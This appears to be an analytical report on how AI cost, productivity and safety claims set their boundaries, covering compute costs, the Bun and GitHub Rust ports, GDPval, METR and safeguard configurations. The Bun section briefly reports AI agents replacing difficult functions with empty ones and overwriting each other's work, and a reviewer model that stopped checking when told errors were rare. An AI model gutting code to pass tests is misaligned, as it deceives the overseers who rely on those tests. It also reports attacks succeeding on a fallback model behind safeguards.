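The October release was still much better documented than OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which put the total cost of the tokens needed to solve ten problems at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. He also read the $2,000 as the cost of each problem, although OpenAI's wording more naturally means the total for all ten. Stating the functional unit more explicitly would have prevented this tenfold misunderstanding.

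In late September, AGMAI, a group of mathematicians who advise on AI, recommended in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that laboratories publish the prompts, time and estimated computing cost for each result. For large releases, it also asked them to report how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. OpenAI followed some of these recommendations a week later, reporting the number of problems tried and the average compute, but it published prompts for only ten of the proofs.

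A benchmark can fix the number of attempts or the budget in advance, so that failed attempts are automatically counted in the result. Epoch AI runs each model four times on each of its open problems, with up to a million tokens of output per run. For a related set of 68 problems, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* sets a default budget of $300 per problem, so a full run can cost at most $20,400.

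### What a proof checker recognises

Many of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This kind of check is about as good a test of success as any field has, but it only covers the statement written in the code, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the theorem in the paper.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the statement is false when a, b and c are all zero. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any proof.

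Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. A count of machine-checked main theorems should therefore start from about 252, not 290.

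Checking a machine-written proof also takes time and compute. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a machine-checked proof of a much older theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. A mathematician would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the code states the theorem correctly. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of code, and a blogger who tried to compile it ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Running a proof checker is cheap compared with having an expert read the proof, but cost per success should still include it.

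### The changing price of o3

A test in December 2024 did much to popularise publishing cost next to score. ARC Prize ran a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that preceded the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two scores on the same 100 private tasks. With six samples per task, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples per task, it scored 87.5% and used about 172 times as much compute.

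A headline that gave only the 87.5% score left out the very large amount of resources used to reach it. ARC Prize's leaderboard had a $10,000 limit, which only the smaller configuration met. Because budgets varied so much, ARC Prize required later results to report efficiency, with cost as a first proxy.

The cost then proved hard to determine because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. ARC Prize had to use other models' prices, and it changed them twice.

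| Price used | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | About $20 | About $3,400 |
| o1-pro's price, March 2025 | About $200 | About $34,000 |
| o3-pro's price, December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

The cost estimates rose tenfold and then fell most of the way back, although the test ended in 2024 and the token count never changed. ARC Prize also published that count, 5.7 billion for the larger configuration, so anyone can recalculate the cost at a new price. ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row of its current table in the last revision. That row lists $167 per task for the smaller configuration on the public puzzles, which matches o1-pro's price. At o3-pro's price, the figure would be about $22.

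Dividing the total bill by the number of solved tasks gives about $35 per solved task for the smaller configuration and $5,200 for the larger. The larger configuration's average understates the cost of each additional success. Going from six samples to 1,024 cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more tasks, or about $38,000 per additional task. ARC Prize estimated that paying a person to solve a task costs about $5.

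The reported costs also excluded other inputs, including OpenAI's training of this version of o3 on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so both the scores and the costs describe a system that customers could not buy.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a technical report on its V3 model in the same month as the o3 test. The report gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Nearly all of those hours went into the main training phase, with about 119,000 for extending the model's context and 5,000 for the final tuning. DeepSeek stated next to the figure that it covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research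 and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also doesn't include salaries or the cost of buying chips instead of renting them.

The press largely ignored the $5.6 million figure until late January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot topped Apple's download charts. By then, DeepSeek had also released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many reports gave the figure as the cost of R1, or of DeepSeek's whole effort, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Most accounts of the fall mentioned the cost figure, though it was not the only reason.

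That comparison is between one training run and whole companies. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $1 billion on servers. The training-run figure also wasn't the cost of R1. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training for R1 at $294,000. That excludes the cost of the base model.

DeepSeek still looks efficient when the boundaries match. Meta reported 30.84 million chip hours for training its largest Llama 3.1 model, also released in 2024, on similar but somewhat faster chips. At $2 an hour, that would be about $62 million, or 11 times DeepSeek's figure, for a model of broadly similar ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei runs a competitor, but his figure and Meta's both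 suggest that DeepSeek's saving was several-fold, perhaps tenfold, and far below the thousandfold implied by a comparison with data centre budgets.

The fault here was mostly with readers. DeepSeek stated its boundary in plain language beside the number, and the number travelled without it.

### The energy in a prompt

Public estimates of the energy used to produce one chatbot answer used to range from about 0.3 to nearly 7 watt-hours, partly because they covered different models and partly because they used different system boundaries. For the open model Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, two measurement methods gave results that differed by a factor of six.

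*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's own records to estimate the energy for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025. The main figure is 0.24 Wh, about what a television uses in nine seconds. It counts the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory alongside them, machines kept idle for surges in demand, and overheads such as cooling. Like wall-plug gain in fusion, it sets the boundary at the electricity the site draws. A narrower figure, meant to resemble earlier studies, counts only the active AI chips and is 0.10 Wh.

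The boundary explains only part of the 2.4-fold difference. The narrower figure also comes from a different sample, the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Readers can use the published components to separate the two effects, just as a full grid of models and harnesses separates the effect of the model from that of the harness.

| Energy counted | Most efficient tenth of data centres | Whole fleet |
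|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips only | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors, memory, idle machines and overheads as well | 0.17 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

Widening the boundary multiplies the figure by 1.7, and moving to the whole fleet multiplies it by another 1.4. A critic of narrow measurements should quote the 1.7, since that is the increase due to the wider boundary.

Both of Google's figures leave out model training, data storage, the external networks that carry the prompt, and the user's phone or computer. Elsworth and colleagues list these exclusions, omitting the external networks and user devices because Google does not control them and leaving training to future work. They judge the energy used by networks inside the data centre to be negligible for a text prompt. Confusingly, they call one computer serving the model a "functional unit", although they report their results per prompt.

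Critics objected more to Google's figures for water and carbon than to its energy figure. Shaolei Ren, who studies computing's water use at the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, an energy researcher in Amsterdam, told The Verge in August 2025 that the estimate of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt was misleading. The estimate includes cooling water at the data centre but not the water that power stations use to generate its electricity. Google had compared its figure with estimates of 45 to 50 millilitres, and the 50-millilitre estimate came from work by Ren and colleagues that included power stations. Under the rule in ISO 14044, Google should not have published that comparison without an adjustment.

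The carbon figure depends on how Google counts the clean energy it buys. Google takes credit for that energy even when it enters a different grid from the one supplying the data centre. This gives 94 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 345 for the grids where its data centres are. Using the grid figure, the electricity for a median prompt would emit about 0.08 grams instead of 0.02. Google's method follows an accepted standard, and the paper gives both factors, but the larger one better reflects emissions from power stations near the data centres.

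The median describes a typical prompt fairly but is a bad basis for estimating total energy use. If 90 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and ten long ones use 5 Wh each, the median is 0.24 Wh but the mean is about 0.72 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss two-thirds of the energy. Google's method smooths the data further by calculating an average for each model, ranking the models by energy use, and reporting the average for whichever model serves the middle prompt. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given 0.34 Wh for an *average* ChatGPT prompt without stating a boundary, so we can't tell from the two companies' figures whose assistant uses less energy.

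Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median prompt may also be well off for Gemini as it runs now, since by the same method the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier. Energy per prompt has also become less useful as a unit. A coding agent can call its model more than 100 times to fix one bug, often processing a long history each time, so energy per prompt is a poor guide to the energy used for the whole job. Energy per repaired bug, including failed attempts, would be a better unit.

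### When to leave out a fixed cost

Whether Google was right to leave out training depends on the decision someone wants to make. Economists distinguish marginal cost, which is what one more unit adds, from average cost, which is total spending divided by total output. Suppose a company spends $6 million training a model, and each answer then costs 0.2 cents to produce. The marginal cost stays at 0.2 cents, while the average cost falls from 0.8 cents after a billion answers to 0.206 cents after 100 billion.

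A person deciding whether to ask one more question should count only the additional energy that question uses, because the training has already happened. A company deciding whether to train the model needs the average energy per prompt, including training, based on a realistic forecast of use. A government planning its electricity supply also needs to include training, but adding the totals for training and use is simpler than working from a figure per prompt.

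What counts as fixed also depends on the time horizon. One extra prompt does not add an idle machine to Google's fleet, so the energy it adds in the short run is presumably below 0.24 Wh. A million new daily users would require more machines, some of them idle at any moment, so 0.24 Wh is closer to the energy each of their prompts would add. Over several years, heavy use also helps fund new models, so the energy used for training no longer looks fixed. Google's wider boundary therefore suits questions about growing demand over months better than questions about one prompt or the whole industry.

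By the same test, DeepSeek's exclusion of research costs makes sense for a team repeating the V3 run from the published method. That team could reasonably budget about $5.6 million for chip rental, since DeepSeek had already paid for the research. A company developing the next such method would also have to pay for its own failed experiments.

The compute spent on failed attempts grows with the number of new successes. Regenerating one of OpenAI's 372 results, knowing that the model can reach it, might take only the three hours, but someone who wants a new result from a similar list of problems should expect to also run the model on about ten others that it fails to solve.

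## Counting human labour in claims of autonomy and productivity

A computing bill leaves out people's work, even if it includes every failed attempt. People can contribute to a result credited to AI at six points: they choose the problem, prepare the inputs, supervise the run, rescue it when it fails, check and select the outputs, and put the chosen output to use. If a mathematician picks a promising conjecture and then spends a week reading 20 wrong proofs, saying that AI proved the theorem leaves out a lot of human work.

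An autonomy claim is mainly about supervision and rescue. "The agent worked for eight hours without help" can be true even if an engineer spent two weeks preparing the job. A productivity claim has to count the labour at all six points and compare the total with the labour needed to do the same job without AI.

### Net time saved

A short formula covers most office tasks:

net time saved = time without AI − time spent prompting and reviewing − (failure rate × time to redo the work)

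Suppose an analyst takes 120 minutes to write a market report. With AI, she spends 10 minutes on the prompt and 25 on checking the draft. Three in ten drafts are unusable, and in those cases she writes the report herself, which takes the full 120 minutes.

120 − (10 + 25) − (0.3 × 120) = 49 minutes

She saves 41% of her time, so she works about 1.7 times as fast. If the model writes a draft in two minutes, its maker could claim a 60-fold speedup by comparing only those two minutes with the 120 she needs without the model. A faster model would save her at most two minutes per report, while halving the failure rate would save 18 and halving the checking time would save 12.5. If the model never failed, each report would still take her 35 minutes, which limits the speedup to 3.4 times.

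The formula assumes that her checks catch every bad draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that a claim about time saved is incomplete without the errors that get through, and proposes reporting a break-even cost. This is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks that go out with an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but three more tasks per 100 go out with an error, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

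Without that second number, the easiest way to save time is to stop checking. If the analyst does this, her timesheet shows 110 minutes saved per report, but three reports in ten now go out unusable. If each of those takes up ten hours of someone's time, the average loss is 180 minutes per report, and the company is 70 minutes per report worse off than without AI.

Lijo applies the break-even cost to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so the tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is an old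 model, but the same calculation works for newer ones.

### GDPval before and after review

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts compared the models' work with a professional's in blind tests on 220 of these tasks. OpenAI announced that frontier models were "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than the experts, but added that these figures "do not capture the human oversight, iteration, and integration steps" of a real workplace (quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI's GDPval LLM benchmark*).

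The paper also estimates what happens when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. It treats the result as good enough whenever graders preferred it to the professional's work.

| Model | Graders preferred its work | Speed, model's time only | Speed after review and rework | Cost, model's bill only | Cost after review and rework |
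|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× faster | 0.87× | 5,172× cheaper | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

The wider boundary reverses the ranking. GPT-4o has the best raw ratios and would make an expert slower, since 0.87 means that the job takes longer than it would without AI. For GPT-5, the numbers fit the formula above. An expert needs 404 minutes for an average task, the model takes about 4.5, review takes 109, and 61% of tasks need redoing:

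404 − (4.5 + 109) − (0.61 × 404) = 44 minutes

That is a saving of 11%. If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new versions until one is good enough, the estimates rise to 1.39 times for speed and 1.63 times for cost.

Several assumptions make the 1.12 speedup too low. An expert would often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and a draft can be usable without beating a professional's. Lijo therefore treats 1.12 as the bottom of a range. The top is 3.56, the speedup if the expert only has to review each draft.

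The paper's data suggest a figure in between. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share needs redoing, people redo about 18% of all tasks and the speedup is about 2.2 times. Roughly 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which is equivalent to about one in 55 of all tasks, and none of the ratios accounts for the damage from such a mistake.

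The comparison also counts the time spent reviewing the model's work but not the professional's, although a supervisor would normally check that too. Adding 109 minutes of review to every piece of human work, including the redone tasks, raises the figure from 1.12 to 1.20.

Other assumptions favour the models. Each task came with full instructions and all the necessary files, and the study excludes the time spent preparing them. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss an error.

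Lijo's October 2026 range still describes GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. If graders preferred a newer model's work 80% of the time and review took as long as before, the paper's formula would give 2.1 times. Review would then take more of the expert's time than rework, so the next large gain would have to come from work that is easier to check.

### Timing people with and without AI

GDPval's ratios combine separate measurements, and nobody in the study did a task both with and without help. METR ran a more direct test in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 issues in open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each issue and recorded how long the work took. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They also misjudged their speedup by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves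 them.

Lijo reproduced the 19% from METR's public data and also calculated a second figure. The 19% describes the typical ratio between times with and without AI, while comparing total hours gives 24%. A manager planning a budget needs the comparison of total hours, because an hour lost on a long issue costs as much as an hour lost on a short one. Since each issue was done only once, nobody can tell how often AI helped, and the share could be anywhere from 3% to 82% of issues.

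The first study used early-2025 tools. In METR's follow-up late that year, the nine developers who returned took 18% less time with AI, or 25% less in total hours. METR warned that selection may have affected the result, and the sample was small, so the change of direction is more believable than its exact size.

### Bun in 11 days

Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

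Sumner's account is detailed enough to show where people came in.

| Point of entry | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | A translation that kept Bun's design and behaviour, with improvements left for later |
| Preparing inputs | The original code, the test suite, a porting guide based on three hours of discussion with Claude, and a trial on three files |
| Supervising | Reading the agents' output for most of the 11 days and changing their instructions |
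| Rescuing failures | Stopping agents from overwriting one another's work, and from replacing difficult functions with empty ones |
| Checking and selecting | Confirming that the tests really ran, and reading much of the new code beside the old |
| Putting to use | Deciding to merge, then handling security findings and regressions |

The test suite may have been the most valuable of these. It makes more than a million checks, and it was written in TypeScript, so it needed no changes to test the Rust version. The agents could therefore check whether a repair worked without asking anyone. Willison (2026) also considered the suite crucial to the project. The old code was just as useful because it served as a specification, settling what the program should do in thousands of situations that nobody would have thought to describe.

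Sumner estimates that the port would have taken about a year for three engineers who knew the code. The existing code and tests don't make this comparison unfair, because a human team would have had them too. But the result is much weaker evidence about writing a new program of that size, with no old version to copy and no existing set of a million checks to pass.

Other copies of Claude did most of the line-by-line review. Each saw only the proposed change and was told to assume the change was wrong. Those instructions were human work too, and they probably mattered. In an experiment by Lijo, a Claude model checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt said 3%, the model mostly stopped looking, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

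The million checks missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), all since fixed. One came from a line that tested a condition and also updated a record. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the version that users get, so the record stopped updating.

The time the port saved depends on when it counts as finished. Finishing in 11 days is 33 times as fast as taking a year by hand. The saving in engineers' time is about a hundredfold, comparing three people for a year with one for 11 days and leaving out colleagues' later work. But the 11 days end when Sumner merged the code into the main project on 14 May. Claude Code started using the Rust version on 17 June, 45 days after the port began. When Sumner published his account on 8 July, ordinary Bun users could get the Rust version only as a preview.

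The 45 days include the time from merging to first use, so it would be unfair to compare them with the time a hand-made port took to reach the merge. If the hand-made port had also needed 34 days between merging and first use, it would have taken 399 days, about nine times as long. Under this assumption, the AI did not shorten the last stage, so the gain falls from 33-fold to ninefold, which is still remarkable for a program of this size.

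Sumner adds that nobody would have spent that year, because Bun could not have paused bug fixes and new features for that long. The realistic alternative was to keep the Zig version and repair its crashes one by one. Net time saved is therefore the wrong measure, because it assumes someone would have done the work anyway. The benefit was a better program, which fixes 128 bugs that the last Zig release still had.

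### GitHub's "just one engineer"

A few months later, GitHub moved the harness behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, as Toub (2026) describes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The port took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in tokens. GitHub promoted it as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls this true in a narrow sense and admits he used a similar headline. Toub drove the port, but teammates built the connections to GitHub's developer kit and reviewed the work.

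The engineer count therefore includes only those who drove the work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Comparing that estimate with one person working for 14.5 weeks would leave out the teammates' labour on the actual job. A fair comparison needs their hours, which the headline omits.

Both ports produced roughly 800,000 lines of Rust, but GitHub's took about nine times as long. Sumner translated everything at once. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub replaced its program piece by piece and kept shipping releases throughout. Because GitHub also kept its service uninterrupted during those 14.5 weeks, the longer time does not mean it had worse models or slower engineers.

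GitHub used automated tests and human review across 128 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are merged. If these pull requests contained all 800,000 lines of new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Nobody can read that much as carefully as a 50-line change, and Jovanović notes that no person read all 800,000 lines. "Reviewed by humans" can mean anything from reading every line to looking at the test results, so anyone making a claim that relies on human review should specify what the reviewers did.

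### More code than releases

A single port is a poor guide to ordinary work, where teams write many small changes and have to agree on what to build. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a ratio of 2.09. The ratio was slightly higher, 2.15, for developers active in both periods, so a change in staff does not explain the rise. It was 2.31 on the company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes months in which an engineer merged none.

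The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, so the extra code was probably not junk, but somebody had to review it. After the order to double output, the average number of review comments per pull request rose by at least 40%, by the study's estimate. With twice as many pull requests, each developer's work received nearly three times as many comments. Comments are only a rough proxy for reviewers' hours, but a company that measured only pull requests would miss the extra review work.

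Demirer, Musolff and Yang extended the output boundary from coding activity to software releases and downloads. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase in activity, each release involved about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

The results of the two studies are compatible, since pull requests can double while releases grow slowly. Developers may split the same work into smaller pieces. They may also put more into each release, in which case a count of releases understates the gain. Testing, design and approval may take as long as before. A team deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the number of changes, while an investor who wants to know whether AI produces more software that people use should look at releases and downloads.

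Some of the extra speed may come from less checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author. For those with signs of AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The study calls some contributors "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. The review rate among them fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%.

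### Finding a flaw in a program or in a few lines

Human preparation can also make a weak model look equal to a strong one. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. A debate followed over claims that much smaller models could match it at finding software flaws. The claims were worth taking seriously, since Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that June found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

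The significance of a match depends on whether the small model searched a whole program or was shown the relevant code. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model shown only that function spots the flaw 90% of the time, but it also raises a false alarm on 1% of sound functions. Run on every function in the program, it would raise about 200 false alarms. An expert who spent half an hour on each would need about 100 hours to rule them out.

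A stronger model might have the same 90% success rate but raise a false alarm on only one function in 10,000. That leaves two false alarms, or an hour of work. A test that uses only the flawed function would score the two models as equal, but adding a few thousand sound functions would be enough to tell them apart.

It can be fair to test a model on a small piece of code. If a harness cuts a program into pieces and passes them to a small, cheap model one at a time, without using information about where the flaw is, the result is fair for that model and harness together. But if a person chose the piece because Mythos had already found a flaw there, Mythos has done the search for the small model. The test then shows that the small model can recognise a known flaw, which is useful for confirming reports but is little evidence that it can find new ones.

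### Waymo's remote staff

People sometimes belong inside the boundary, and excluding them would invalidate the result. Waymo runs taxis without a driver in the car. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, *Fortune* reported in November 2026.

Waymo says its cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, such as which way to go around a blocked lane, but that the car still does the driving. Staff also maintain the cars and decide where they may go. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after several cars entered a construction closure.

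The 82% figure has the right boundary for a passenger, or for a city deciding whether to allow the service. They want to know how often people get hurt, and the remote staff should be included because nobody offers the service without them. The main reservations are that Waymo did the analysis itself and that the figure for "comparable human drivers" is an estimate, which could be too high or too low.

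The crash rate does not show how safe the car would be without remote help, because all the miles come from a service where help was available. Remote advice probably does little to prevent a collision that develops in a second or two, because there is no time to ask for it. It could matter more in slower situations, where a car without help might stop in a dangerous place or choose a bad way out.

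It also doesn't show how much labour the service saves. Measuring that would require comparing the hours remote and maintenance staff work per ride with the hours a taxi driver works per ride. To assess the car's own ability, the most useful additional data would be how often cars request help, how long they wait for a response, and what they do when none comes.

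## Reporting safety tests of models, safeguards and deployed systems

Waymo's crash figures cover a taxi service, including the remote staff who advise its cars. Developers of language models often publish safety scores for the model alone, and researchers have argued since 2024 about whether such a score can show that anything is safe.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. In one of their examples, a phishing email might tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The text is ordinary for an office email, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write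 phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

The same problem comes up with other kinds of misuse. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so guaranteeing that a model never helps would mean having it refuse all bioengineering requests. People running a disinformation campaign can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also see promise in monitoring accounts, because an analyst who can read hundreds of a customer's requests can judge that customer's purpose far better than a model can from a single request.

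They allow a few exceptions. Some output is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they think it important that models refuse to produce it. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudity, since that restricts users much less than a ban on writing emails would. They also accept that it makes sense to study models when the harm comes from people trusting wrong answers.

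In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures belong on the model and others on the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This partly answers a different question, because O'Keefe asks where a developer should intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether safety can be judged from the model alone. Better brakes make a car safer, even though nobody can work out its accident rate from the brakes alone. O'Keefe's objection to blanket statements also applies more to the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than to its text, which allows for refusals by the model.

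### One model with two sets of safeguards

In 2026, Anthropic began selling one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest pair, released in November, as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, calls them "two configurations" of one model.

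Anthropic vets the customers of Mythos but not those of Fable, even though both use the same trained network. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because whether the model is safe to offer also depends on its safeguards and who the customers are.

Safeguards can also change which model answers a request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests on some topics instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In July, after an interruption in access, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. The software blogger paddo recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that an outside tester found within a day that the weights had not changed and that the cause was a filter passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

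Anthropic published scores for both configurations in the 5.1 pair, Fable and Mythos, in one table. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. A company choosing a coding assistant needs Fable's score, while someone forecasting AI capabilities needs Mythos's.

According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the older model, which takes over when the safeguards trigger. An evaluator who tested only the newer model would have missed all of these failures, even though Fable customers can encounter them.

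### A change that stays with the weights

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 with weights that anyone can download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

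A filter on Moonshot's servers would not have protected the downloadable version, because requests to a model running on someone's own machine never reach those servers. Moonshot could publish the filter with the weights, but a misuser would not run it. Removing material from the training data changes the weights themselves, so it affects every copy, but anyone with the weights can undo the change by training the model further on the missing material.

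This case supports O'Keefe because, once people can download a model, changing the model itself is one of the few protections its developer still controls. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection helps explain why that protection is limited. Much of the software knowledge an attacker needs is also useful to programmers and people defending their own systems, so a developer can't remove all of it without making the model worse at ordinary work.

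How to interpret the 81% score depends on what it is compared with. The model would have scored 90.5% without the removal, so the removal doubled its failures, from 9.5% of the test to 19%. But the previous Kimi model scored 33%, so a misuser who switches to K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do. The 33% is more relevant to marginal risk than the 90.5%, and the scores of other companies' downloadable models would be relevant too.

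A company can adjust safeguards on its own servers after releasing a model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but kept virology and toxicology off limits. Anthropic could also have tightened the filter if it had proved too weak. Moonshot can't make either change to copies that people have already downloaded.

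*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what AI systems can do, recommends combining controls on training data, changes to the weights and guardrails around the finished system, because each fails in its own way when used alone. Of the three, only the guardrails are lost when someone downloads the weights. A safety report on a downloadable model therefore has to state which results depend on guardrails.

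### Safety scores in three harnesses

Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards, but a harness can change a safety score even without a filter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models from early 2026 the same questions directly and in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

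The first harness, ReAct, lets a model reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the critic harness, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once. The map-reduce harness has the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each one separately, and combine the answers.

Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within two percentage points as negligible, and both of these differences fall within that margin. In map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

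"Safe" means something different on each of the four benchmarks, and so does the effect of map-reduce.

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Questions | Change in map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the true answer over a common misconception | 817 | −19.3 points |
| BBQ | Not relying on a social stereotype | 800 | About −8 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 500 | +8.4 points |
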